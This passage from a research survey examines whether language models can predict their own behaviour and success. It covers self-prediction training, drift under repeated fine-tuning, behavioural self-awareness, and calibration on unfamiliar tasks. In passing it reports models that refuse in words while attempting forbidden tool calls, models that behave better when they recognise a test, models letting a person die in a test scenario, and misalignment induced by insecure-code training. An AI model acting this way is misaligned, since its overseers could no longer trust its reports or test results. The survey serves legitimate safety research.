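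A model can also say one thing and do another when handling a request. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested six leading models in regulated fields and found cases in which a model refused a harmful request in words but still tried to make forbidden tool calls. It counted 219 such cases even when the instructions stressed safety. The wording of those instructions changed the results by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model. A self-prediction made under one set of instructions might therefore be badly wrong under another.

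Poor planning could explain only some of the mismatches between models' preferences and their actions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their answers to questions, then used those preferences to predict the outcomes of games. It looked only at the final round, where there are no later moves to plan for. The predictions still differed from the observed outcomes, most consistently in how much money the model itself received.

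A model can even act against its own correct description of its immediate circumstances. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a small open model navigate a grid with walls, a key and a locked door. In three cases, the model walked into a wall although, when asked separately, it correctly reported that the way was blocked. Okcu and colleagues present these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common the problem is.

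### Tests that models recognise

A model's wrong prediction about itself can look right if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model never misuses a tool when it recognises a test, but does so in 2 per cent of real cases. If it predicts that it will never misuse the tool, the prediction will match its behaviour in every test it recognises but be wrong about real use. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite evidence that models can distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use.

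This could account for some of the good behaviour in Blandfort and Pawar's study, where some tasks included a conspicuous forbidden tool that the stronger models often did not use.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young recommend testing agents in realistic scenarios and checking that the tests catch models already known to misbehave. But realistic scenarios are hard to write. When Blandfort and Pawar had a model generate scenarios and ran the tested models on them, the resulting predictions of behaviour scored only +0.14 on average. The score for Agentic misalignment was much higher, at +0.56, but it fell to +0.27 when they showed the scenario writer the original test material. The copies reproduced the original's format, an inbox full of emails, but rarely the combination of pressures that had made models misbehave. In one original scenario, some models had let a person die in up to 85 per cent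 of runs, but models behaved well in nearly all the copies of it.

### When stated preferences predict behaviour

Other studies have found that models' stated preferences do predict some of their behaviour. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured models' preferences among various entities, then tested whether these predicted behaviour when the models weren't told how to act. Earlier work had usually given models such instructions, so its results may only show that models follow them. Slama and colleagues studied this question because a model can't strategically pursue a harmful goal unless its preferences affect what it does. Blandfort and Pawar count this study among several in which stated preferences or values predicted behaviour in particular settings.

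They object that none of these studies included a prediction made without consulting the model. If most models share a preference and act on it, a model's statement will match its behaviour even if the statement only describes what assistants generally prefer. Such a statement could still be a useful forecast of a typical model's behaviour.

The form of the question also matters. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), who studied 24 models, point out that forcing a model to choose between two options mixes its real preferences with effects of the question format. Part of any measured gap between stated preferences and behaviour may therefore come from how researchers asked the question. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, models did better when asked which of two situations they were more likely to act in (+0.22) than when asked for a rate (+0.04).

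A model's consistent choices between stated outcomes are good evidence of how it will answer similar questions, but much weaker evidence of what it will do when the task no longer looks like such a choice. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a ranking to each model's choices. The rankings predicted choices between other pairs with 94.4 per cent accuracy. When the paper used the same rankings in experiments on behaviour, it reported a gap between what the models preferred and what they did.

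## When the behaviour changes after the prediction was learned

If models describe AI assistants in general because nobody has trained them to describe themselves, fine-tuning each model on records of its own behaviour could help. However, this training can cause behavioural drift, meaning that it changes the model's behaviour and therefore the correct answers.

### A loop with a moving target

Blandfort and Pawar write one round of this training as

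G(M) = finetune(M₀, behaviour(M)),

where M₀ is the original model and M is the model whose behaviour supplies the training records. In the first round, M is M₀ itself. The result, M₁ = G(M₀), has learned to describe M₀. If M₁ behaves differently, researchers can measure its behaviour and train a fresh copy of M₀ on the new records, which gives M₂ = G(M₁), and so on. A fixed point is a model M* for which G(M*) = M*. Its training records describe the model it has become, and not an earlier one.

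Whether the rounds lead to a fixed point depends on how much the training changes the behaviour. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model gives in to 60 per cent of users' objections, and that after fine-tuning to report a rate of r per cent, it gives in to 20 + 0.5r per cent of them.

| Round | Rate the model reports (%) | Rate at which it gives in (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
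| 2 | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| 3 | 45 | 42.5 | 2.5 |

The error halves each time, and both rates approach 40 per cent. Now suppose the training has a stronger effect in the opposite direction, so that a model taught to report r gives in to 100 − 1.5r per cent. This also has a fixed point at 40. But if the first model reports 44 per cent, it gives in to 34. The second reports 34 and gives in to 49, and the third reports 49 and gives in to 26.5. The errors grow from 10 percentage points to 15 and then 22.5.

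The theory of performative prediction covers predictions that change what they predict, such as election forecasts that affect how parties campaign. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, restate the theorem that Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

εβ/γ < 1.

ε limits how far the data can move for a given change in the weights, β limits how quickly the slope of the loss (the error that training minimises) can change, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. In the example, the reported rate corresponds to the weights. If the loss is half the squared error, β and γ are both 1, so the condition is ε < 1. ε is 0.5 in the first case and 1.5 in the second.

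The theorem gives no assurance about real language models. As the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out, the guarantee disappears if any of its assumptions fails, and a neural network's loss doesn't have the required curvature in its weights. Mofakhami and colleagues prove a version that needs curvature only in the network's predictions, but they assume that the data depend on the weights only through those predictions. This assumption is reasonable for a bank's lending model, because applicants respond to its decisions and never see its weights. It fails in self-prediction, because two sets of weights can give identical self-predictions and still behave differently.

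A fixed point may also not exist. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that this can happen when a small change in a prediction makes the outcome jump, such as when someone acts only if a prediction passes a threshold. A language model at temperature 0 has many such thresholds because it always picks the token with the highest score. If training a model to predict "I would refuse" made it comply, and training it to predict "I would comply" made it refuse, repeated retraining would alternate between the two predictions forever.

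Drift can raise a model's self-prediction score by making its behaviour easier to predict. For example, a model could reduce its error to zero by refusing every request and predicting that it will. Researchers have to control for this effect.

### Predictions that followed a deliberate change

Binder and colleagues tested whether a model's self-predictions change when its behaviour is deliberately changed. They took the version of GPT-4o that they had trained to predict itself and fine-tuned it again on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to ordinary prompts, none of which asked the model about itself. On held-out prompts where GPT-4o's behaviour had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent. Results were similar for GPT-4 and weaker for GPT-3.5.

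A predictor that had learned only patterns in the original records should have favoured the old behaviour. Binder and colleagues treat the result as indirect evidence of introspection, because another model trained on the same 1,000 answers probably wouldn't have changed in the same way on new prompts.

Still, at least 42.9 per cent of the predictions matched neither behaviour. The experiment also can't rule out a shortcut in which the model ignores the hypothetical and just works out the second letter of the next country. If fine-tuning changes which country the model picks, it will probably change the pick in the hypothetical question too. The shortcut hardly matters for forecasting, but it means the result may hold only for questions the model can rewrite in this way.

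### Four models trained on their own records

Blandfort and Pawar applied the loop to four open models with a different kind of target. They used a large set of yes-or-no questions about a model's views and habits, sorted into 151 categories. In some questions "yes" affirms the behaviour, and in others "no" does. The target was the gap between how often the model affirms the behaviour in the two kinds of question. If a model affirms wanting influence in 70 per cent of the questions where "yes" affirms it and 40 per cent of those where "no" does, the gap is 30 points. Blandfort and Pawar chose this measure because the gaps barely correlate across models, so knowing how AI assistants generally behave shouldn't help to predict them.

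In each training example, the model saw several questions of one kind and had to predict how many out of 100 similar questions it would answer with "yes". The right answer was the model's measured rate. The table gives correlations over 40 categories left out of training and shows how much the training changed the gap on average.

| Model | Behavioural drift | Before training, with its own behaviour | After training, with the training target | After training, with its own re-measured behaviour |
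|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.042 | −0.173 | 0.713 | 0.719 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.051 | 0.761 | 0.942 | 0.949 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.117 | 0.762 | 0.949 | 0.851 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.269 | 0.463 | 0.736 | 0.934 |

All four models predicted their own gaps better after training. Blandfort and Pawar add that accuracy against the training target overstates self-knowledge. Llama drifted most, and they note that its predictions partly describe its earlier behaviour.

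Qwen's figures fit that account, since its predictions match its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. Llama's figures, as printed, show the opposite. They would mean that its predictions kept up with a large change in its behaviour, which would be a striking success. Most likely, Llama's two figures were swapped. If so, the deficit on current behaviour increases with drift, from zero in Gemma and DeepSeek to 0.10 in Qwen and 0.20 in Llama, as the text describes. A footnote calls Llama's figure for its own behaviour a conservative estimate because it rests on a subsample of 100 questions. That description fits 0.736 better than 0.934, but only the underlying data could confirm the swap.

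Even the correct figures would measure only part of the drift. If training raised every gap by 20 points, each prediction would become 20 points too low, but the correlations would stay the same.

### More typical behaviour and narrow gains

The training did not include the evaluations described earlier. On one of them, DiscrimEval, which measures whether a model favours some demographic groups, the models' reports about themselves became more accurate after training. But for three of the four models, predictions based only on other models' behaviour also became more accurate, because training had made those three behave more like other models.

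Blandfort and Pawar therefore subtract the rise in self-reports' correlation with other models' behaviour from the rise in their correlation with the model's own behaviour. For Gemma, the correlation with its own behaviour rose by 0.41 and the correlation with other models' behaviour rose by 0.12, so the gain specific to Gemma was the difference, 0.29. The difference was 0.14 for DeepSeek, 0.09 for Llama and 0.07 for Qwen. When they trained Llama on single responses instead, as Binder and colleagues had done, the difference was essentially zero.

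Only Gemma's result is convincing. DeepSeek's reports improved by just 0.04, and most of its remainder arose because other models' behaviour had become a worse guide to DeepSeek's. Another table in the same appendix omits DiscrimEval for Llama and Qwen because their behaviour on it was too noisy to score.

Training on single responses produced the sharpest contrast. Blandfort and Pawar trained each model on 30,000 examples of the kind Binder and colleagues had used, such as predicting the second word of a response. They then tested how well each model predicted its responses to new prompts of this kind and its rates of behaviour across situations.

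| Model | Accuracy on single responses (%) | Most-common-answer baseline (%) | Correlation for rates, from a description | Correlation for rates, given the exact items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8 → 73.6 | 43.2 | 0.18 → 0.19 | 0.45 → 0.50 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2 → 70.2 | 42.6 | 0.13 → 0.20 | 0.23 → 0.24 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9 → 64.7 | 38.7 | 0.03 → −0.03 | 0.20 → 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2 → 71.4 | 38.4 | 0.02 → 0.04 | 0.40 → 0.33 |

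Training greatly improved the accuracy of self-prediction on held-out data, confirming on newer models what *Looking Inward* had found. The predictions of rates hardly changed. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that training at one level of description improves predictions only at that level, and only for the kinds of question used in training.

The paper's results contain one exception. After training on rates, Gemma also predicted its behaviour better when it could see the exact test items, with the average correlation rising from 0.20 to 0.48. The paper attributes this gain to PropensityBench alone, where the correlation rose from 0.12 to 0.72, but it also rose by 0.14 to 0.23 on the other three evaluations. No other model improved in this way. Llama's correlation on PropensityBench fell from 0.51 to −0.13 after the same training.

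Blandfort and Pawar suggest, as an interpretation, that the network already computes a property of a single response while processing the prompt, so training only has to connect that information to an answer. On this account, no single forward pass contains a rate over many situations, so training can only attach a remembered number to each kind of question, which doesn't help with a new kind. One test they propose is to show a model all the items for a condition at once, ask for the overall rate, and compare the result with the average of its answers about each item. If the model can't combine the items itself, the average should be more accurate, even though both methods use the same information.

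### Keeping the behaviour still

*Introspective Coupling* offers a more hopeful result. The paper, released in June 2026, also trains models on records of their earlier behaviour, but it adds a penalty for drifting. In the main experiments, Qwen3-8B answers multiple-choice questions that include a hint such as "Hint: A". It then has to say whether its answer would change without the hint, and to what. For a model M, the training minimises

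L(M) = E[−log p_M(e | q)] + λ · E[D(p_M₀(y | x) ‖ p_M(y | x))].

The first term is small when the model gives the recorded explanation e in reply to the question q. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and current models' responses to ordinary prompts, so it grows as the behaviour drifts. λ sets the weight of the second term.

The penalty reduced drift but did not eliminate it, so the old and new behaviour still called for different explanations on some prompts. On those prompts, the model's explanation fitted its current behaviour 79 per cent of the time, although every explanation in its training described the original model. The figure was 82 per cent for judging people in stories from an internet forum and 63 per cent for predicting refusals. Without the penalty (λ = 0), the explanations fitted the original model's behaviour better than the current model's.

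One possible reason is that the new behaviour was easier to explain. To check this, the experimenters trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on the changed model's behaviour and explanations. The copy explained the changed model correctly 78.5 per cent of the time, about 10 points below the changed model's own score of about 88 per cent. This comes close to the comparison that *Looking Inward* lacked, in which a near-twin trains on the same model's records.

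The paper's hypothesis is that restraining drift helps because the explanations in training must mostly agree with what the model does at that moment. A plausible reason is that the model can produce the recorded answers either by learning facts about the original model or by working out its own behaviour and reporting that. With the penalty, the model's behaviour still matched the original's on about 86 per cent of prompts, so reporting its own behaviour would usually give the recorded answer. Without the penalty, the match fell to about 54 per cent, so reporting its own behaviour would be wrong nearly half the time.

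The experimenters tested the hypothesis by replacing the training explanations at every step, so that a chosen share agreed with the model's current behaviour and the rest were random alternatives. When the share was 0.7 or more, the model's explanations followed its current behaviour. At 0.6 or less, they stopped being accurate about either the current model or the original. The amount of drift stayed about the same throughout, which suggests that accuracy depends on how often the training explanations agree with the current behaviour rather than on how close the model is to the original.

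The 0.7 figure isn't a general constant. In another experiment, the training explanations came from Llama-3.1-8B, whose behaviour had the same correct explanation as the original Qwen's in only 53 per cent of cases. Even when all the training explanations came from Llama, Qwen's explanations still fitted its own current behaviour best, although their accuracy fell from 88 to 69 per cent. The threshold experiment also used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) five times the usual one, because random labels did little harm at the usual rate.

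The learning rate results are a bigger problem for the hypothesis. Raising the learning rate made the model drift much further from the behaviour that its explanations described, so under the hypothesis, the explanations should have stopped tracking the current behaviour. They did become less accurate overall, but the margin by which they matched the current behaviour better than the original grew. At the lowest rate, where drift was smallest, they matched the current behaviour no better than the original. The paper reports this as counter-evidence and does not explain it.

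### Shared computation and invented questions

If a model explains its behaviour by working it out, interfering with the computation behind the behaviour should also disturb the explanation. *Introspective Coupling* tests this with activation patching, which copies the network's internal activity from one prompt into the same position in another. It uses pairs of prompts with the same hint but different behaviour, patches one position at a time, and measures how much the scores for the answer and the explanation change. Across positions, the two effects correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty and 0.20 in the original model.

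This is better evidence for self-simulation than accuracy alone, but incomplete. The 0.89 applies to the model's answer with the hint, while the explanation must also give the answer without it. For the answer without the hint, patching changed the behaviour and the explanation together when copying in one direction but not in the other, and the paper does not explain the difference.

One experiment tested whether the skill extends to new behaviour. Alongside the usual explanation training, the model learned answers to nonsense questions about fictional science, but received no explanations for them. It could then say what its answer would be without the hint, and whether that was a change, with 90.5 per cent accuracy. On nonsense questions it had never seen in any form, its accuracy was 79.8 per cent. A second model, which had the explanation training but not the nonsense questions, explained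 the first model's behaviour only at chance level.

The 79.8 per cent on the invented questions is the more informative figure, because the model may have remembered its answers to the training questions. It always adopted the hint on the invented questions, so its main task was to report which option it would otherwise have picked. The format was still familiar, though, and each model in the study was tested on the same kind of cue it was trained on. The result shows that a model's explanations can still match its behaviour on new questions, but not that a model trained to explain the effect of hints could predict anything else about itself.

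### How far the two studies agree

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in training. Blandfort and Pawar describe no penalty on drift, so their method resembles the version of *Introspective Coupling* in which explanations continued to match the original model. On that comparison, the two studies agree, at least for Qwen. Gemma drifted so little that its old and new behaviour were almost the same, so its results can't help distinguish between them.

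The method of fine-tuning may matter too. Blandfort and Pawar used LoRA, which freezes each matrix of weights W and trains a correction to it,

W + (α/r)BA,

where B and A are two thin matrices, α is a scaling factor, and the rank r is the number of columns in B. A low rank leaves little room for change. In *Introspective Coupling*, explanations favoured current behaviour only when the rank was 96 or more, and at ranks of 80 and below the effect was missing or slightly reversed. Low-rank training also caused less drift than full fine-tuning, so drift can't be the only factor.

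If Llama's disputed figures are correct as printed, its predictions followed its behaviour through the largest drift of the four models with no loss of accuracy, which the learning-rate result suggests is possible. If the figures are swapped, Llama is another model whose predictions better describe its behaviour before the change.

Unlike Blandfort and Pawar's study, *Introspective Coupling* covers only single responses to single prompts, and how an edit would change them. Blandfort and Pawar's training also worked well at that level. Neither study shows that predictions of a rate can track drift in behaviour while skill learned on one kind of question carries over to another. Researchers could repeat the training on rates with full fine-tuning and a penalty on drift, then score the predictions against both old and new behaviour. This would show whether the fixed-point problem is inherent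 in rates or a result of how Blandfort and Pawar trained their models.

If predictions can be made to follow behaviour as it changes, there is no need to run the loop G to convergence. Records of the old behaviour would be enough, because the model would have learned from them a method for predicting its behaviour rather than a set of facts about it.

### Descriptions that nobody taught

Models can sometimes describe a new habit without any training in self-description. *Tell me about yourself* (Betley et al., 2025) reports that models fine-tuned to make risky choices or write insecure code could name the trait when asked about themselves, even though the training data never mentioned it.

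Such descriptions can also change when the behaviour changes again. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code. Both kinds of training are known to make models harmful in unrelated ways. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on correct answers or secure code to reverse the effect. The table shows averages over the three sizes, on scales from 0 to 1.

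| Stage | Measured harmfulness | Model's rating of its own harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| After wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The original models averaged 0.07 for harmfulness and rated their own harmfulness at 0.04 on average. Across 15 models, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.79. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that a model's self-assessment carries useful information about its safety.

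The trivia models are weaker evidence for this than the correlation suggests. A model that has learned to answer questions wrongly might call itself harmful only because "harmless" looks like the correct answer. That would also explain why the models rated themselves so much less harmful after training on correct answers, while their behaviour recovered much less. Someone relying on those ratings would have thought the models nearly safe. The code models don't have this problem, and their ratings followed their behaviour more closely on average. Even so, the smallest became slightly more harmful after training on the secure code, going from 0.21 to 0.23.

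Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated Betley's experiments on open models to find what the training changes inside the network. A very small change, a rank-1 LoRA adapter in a single layer, was enough to make one model describe itself as risk-seeking in every test response and another call its code insecure in 85 per cent of responses. Adding a single steering vector (a fixed list of numbers) to the network's activations had nearly the same effect.

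The vectors for different habits had almost nothing in common. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from −0.27 to 0.19 between the risk vectors and the code vectors. Removing from each risk vector whatever it shared with a code vector barely changed the descriptions of risk-taking. Applying the vectors for one habit to questions about the other produced the trained description in only 10 to 22 per cent of responses. Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that the models' self-awareness is specific to each domain rather than general.

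The transfer test doesn't quite show that. A risk vector gives a model no reason to write insecure code, so the model may be right not to say that it does. The score also counts how often a response names the trained trait, without checking the response against the steered model's behaviour. A vector that makes the idea of risk more prominent could affect both the model's choices and its descriptions, with no self-examination linking them. Even on that reading, the ability to describe a habit comes with that particular habit, and nothing in these results suggests that describing one habit helps a model describe another. *Introspection Adapters* tries to train a more general ability.

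These findings also limit Blandfort and Pawar's idea that no single forward pass contains a general tendency. A tendency that one steering vector can produce is present in every forward pass, which may be why a model can name it without being taught to. But adding the same vector every time would not make a model give in to users more often about law than about chemistry. In Blandfort and Pawar's evaluations, models have to predict this kind of difference between conditions.

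## Predicting success on unfamiliar tasks

In studies of self-prediction, researchers have most often measured how well models predict whether they will get something right. A model that could predict which tasks it would fail could hand them to a person or a stronger model. This matters most on unfamiliar tasks, where past results are the least reliable guide.

### Why correctness is a different target

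The second character of a response depends only on the response. Correctness also depends on the world. If a(x) is the true answer to question x, the behaviour property is

g(x, M(x)) = 1 if M(x) = a(x), and 0 otherwise.

A model could predict its response perfectly and still misjudge whether that response is correct. Suppose a model would name Sydney as the capital of Australia. Simulating its response would give "Sydney" but wouldn't reveal the mistake. A sign of uncertainty, such as "Canberra" having almost the same probability, would be more useful.

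A model can also predict whether it will answer correctly without predicting its answer. Almost any model will struggle with a question about an obscure footballer of the 1920s, so a model that judges difficulty well can be mistaken for one with self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar's models, for example, mostly had the same strong and weak exam subjects.

Changes in the world can also cause a concept shift. After an election, a model's answer to "Who is the prime minister?" may become wrong even though its weights and response have not changed.

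### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its predictions match how often it succeeds, so that it gets 70 per cent of questions right when it gives itself a 70 per cent chance. A model shows discrimination if it gives higher predictions to the questions it will get right than to those it will get wrong. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

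Either can survive a shift without the other. In this invented example, a model makes predictions about three sets of 100 questions.

| | Familiar questions | Unfamiliar set A | Unfamiliar set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of success | 90% on 50 questions, 30% on 50 | 90% on 50 questions, 30% on 50 | 40% on all 100 |
| Correct answers | 45 and 15 | 30 and 3 | 40 |
| Average prediction (%) | 60 | 60 | 40 |
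| Actual success (%) | 60 | 33 | 40 |
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The 60 successes and 40 failures on the familiar questions make 2,400 pairs of one success and one failure. The success has the higher prediction in 1,575 pairs and the two tie in 750, so counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of (1,575 + 375)/2,400, or 0.81. On set A the model ranks questions as well as before but is badly overconfident. Its predictions on set B are calibrated, but they can't help anyone choose which questions to give it.

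The Brier score is the average of (p − c)², where p is the prediction and c is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better. Both faults raise the score, which is why sets A and B have similar scores although different things went wrong.

The fault in set A is easier to repair. Someone with a few marked answers from that set could learn to read "90" as 60 and "30" as 6. No such rule can help with set B, because every question has the same prediction.

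### Training a model to estimate what it knows

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models at Anthropic to estimate the probability that they knew the answer to a question. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and counted how many were right. They then added an extra output to the model and fine-tuned the whole model so that this output matched the share of right answers. In early experiments, they also tried asking the model to state a percentage in words, but saw no major gains on new kinds of question.

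The table shows results for their largest model (52 billion parameters), first after training on trivia alone, then after training on the first four tasks listed.

| Test questions | AUROC, trivia training | AUROC, four-task training | Brier score, trivia training | Brier score, four-task training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
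| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| School maths problems | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

Arithmetic is a real case like set A. The model trained on trivia ranked arithmetic questions even better than trivia questions, but its Brier score on arithmetic was more than four times as high as it was after training included arithmetic. Most of the error probably came from the level of the estimates rather than their order. When the task was to predict the last word of a passage, both the level and the order were poor. The model gave low estimates to nearly everything and ranked the questions only a little better than chance.

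Adding tasks to the training made them familiar, so the improvements on those tasks aren't evidence of generalisation. Only the school maths problems were left out of training both times. Broader training improved the ranking on those problems, but it also made a mostly underconfident model overconfident, so a correction fitted to the first model would have made the second model's predictions worse.

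Self-prediction did generalise in some respects. Larger models were better at ranking unfamiliar questions by how likely they were to answer them correctly, and the estimates responded to information in the prompt, although no training example had taught them to. The model estimated an 18 per cent chance of correctly answering which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. The estimate rose to 78 per cent when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. Misleading hints for maths problems also raised the estimates, though by less than good hints did.

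*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) trains models so that their replies to "Do you know the answer?" match what they do when asked the question directly. In one of its examples, the untrained model correctly named a brown, fibrous type of coal but said it didn't know when asked whether it knew the answer. In another, it admitted it didn't know when asked directly, then invented a detailed answer when asked whether it knew.

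### Overconfidence before and during a task

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 Python tasks. They turned off written reasoning so that the models couldn't solve the tasks before predicting. All the models were overconfident, though most ranked the tasks better than chance. Within the Claude family, more capable models were less overconfident and seemed to rank tasks better, but there was no such trend in the Llama and GPT families. The newest models tested, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, are well behind the best of December 2026.

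A second experiment let the models learn from experience. Each model received nine successive offers of work, which it could accept or decline, earning a dollar for each success and losing one for each failure. It could do about half the tasks, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting roughly half, and its profits rose. Its AUROC didn't improve, so it had become more cautious without getting better at telling which tasks it could do. Caution was enough to raise its profits because it already had some ability to rank the tasks. GPT-4.1 hardly lowered its predictions and made almost no profit. Every model remained overconfident after repeated failures, although its decisions were roughly rational given its predicted chances of success.

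A model may not get better at predicting its success as it works through a longer task. Barkan and colleagues had ten models repair real software and asked them to re-estimate their chance of success after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose even on tasks they would fail, though more slowly than on tasks they would complete. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned in writing did no better than the others.

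Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (*Blind Spots*, October 2026) tested three models on two sets of command-line tasks for agents, and asked for a predicted chance of success before each task. Overconfidence here is the average prediction minus the actual success rate.

| Model | Success on easier set (%) | Success on harder set (%) | Overconfidence on easier set (points) | Overconfidence on harder set (points) |
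|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8 | 62.3 | 13 | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1 | 31.5 | 22 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0 | 21.6 | 38 | 41 |

Overconfidence grew by only 2 or 3 points on the harder set. Tmax-9B's success rate fell by about 24 points, so its average prediction must have fallen by about 22. The models' predictions largely adjusted to the harder tasks, and most of their overconfidence was already present on the easier set.

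This is a mild test of generalisation, since harder tasks aren't necessarily out-of-distribution and both sets consist of similar work. GLM-5.2 is also far from the best available model. The leading systems solve 87.4 per cent of the harder set.

A model's prediction can reflect the task rather than the model's own ability. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88 per cent chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

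Models may predict their success better when they rate something other than their confidence. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models rate their effort, ability and several other things on 38 tasks. The best rating for each model beat its confidence by an average of about 7 to 10 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100). That comparison favours the alternatives, because the best of seven ratings was chosen after the results were known, but effort and ability were the best rating often enough to suggest a real advantage. The models gave most of the ratings after doing the task, so their effort ratings might partly reflect how much they had just written. However, Bhattacharyya and colleagues report that ratings given beforehand also predicted failure more reliably than confidence did.

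### Reading the network instead of asking

Researchers can estimate whether a model's answer is correct from its stated confidence, from the probability the network assigns to the answer, or from a probe trained on its internal activity, like those that predict a response's length. A probe for correctness often does well on data similar to its training data but fails on new data, because many patterns of activity accompany correct answers without helping to produce them.

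In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues try to use only the activity that produces the answer. Their main method, counterfactual simulation, asks whether the network is still solving the problem in the way that worked before. Take questions about whether an item's price lies between two limits:

1. Researchers propose the intermediate results that a correct solution needs, such as whether the price is above the lower limit.
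2. They search for the part of the network's activity that holds such a result. If they have found it, copying that part from one question's run into another's changes the second answer in the way the proposed solution implies.
3. Given a new question, they copy the same part of its activity into the runs of several old questions that the model answered correctly.
4. They count how often the old questions' answers come out as the proposed solution implies.

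For example, if the new item costs less than the lower limit, copying that result into an old run should turn a "yes" into a "no". In symbols, if h_old and h_new are the activities in the two runs and P is the projection that keeps only the chosen part, the altered activity is

h = h_old + P(h_new − h_old).

The score for the new question is the share of old runs that give the expected answer. If an unfamiliar prompt stops the model from using its usual method, the copied part is less likely to contain a usable result, so the old runs will give the expected answer less often.

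Huang and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama-3-8B by changing details that shouldn't affect the right answer. Each cell shows AUROC before and after the change.

| Task and change | Probability of the response | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price limits, different currency sign | 0.79 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
| Identifying which of two people received something, names from another language | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
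| Multiple-choice exam, distracting text added | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.79 → 0.81 |

On the price questions, the ordinary probe was the best of the three methods before the change, but afterwards it was no better than the response's probability. Counterfactual simulation was the best method on 8 of the 10 changes tested. Its lead was small on the exam, where the researchers knew little beyond the multiple-choice format about how the model reaches an answer.

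That dependence on a known solution seriously limits the method on unfamiliar tasks. The changes were also superficial, since a different currency sign leaves the same problem to solve. And because the method has to run the model on the new question, it can be used to flag an unreliable answer, but not when running the model is too expensive or dangerous.

Campos, Klassert and Ulges tried the approach on code in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (November 2026). Two models wrote programs and judged whether each was correct, and the predictors estimated whether that judgement was right. When the programming language changed, the AUROC of an ordinary probe on Qwen3-Coder-30B fell from 0.76 to 0.67. The AUROC of a probe restricted to the activity that controls the judgement fell only from 0.76 to 0.73. Probes restricted to random parts of the same size did much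 worse, so the benefit came from choosing the right part and not just from using less of the network.

The second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed no reliable benefit. On Qwen3-Coder, every trained predictor did no better than chance when moved from programming puzzles to practical tasks, with AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.49. The model's own probability for its judgement, which required no training on correctness, did slightly better at 0.55. Its AUROC hardly changed from 0.64 across programming languages. In these experiments, this untrained signal was usually weaker than the trained predictors on familiar data, so its performance had less room to drop on unfamiliar data.

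### Whether a model's own activity is special

If a model has privileged access to its own chances of success, its network's activity should predict its correctness better than another network's does.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes on the activity of three models as they read a question, before answering it. To predict whether Llama would be right, for example, one probe used Llama's activity and another used Gemma's. On the full test sets, a model's own activity gave little or no consistent advantage over another model's.

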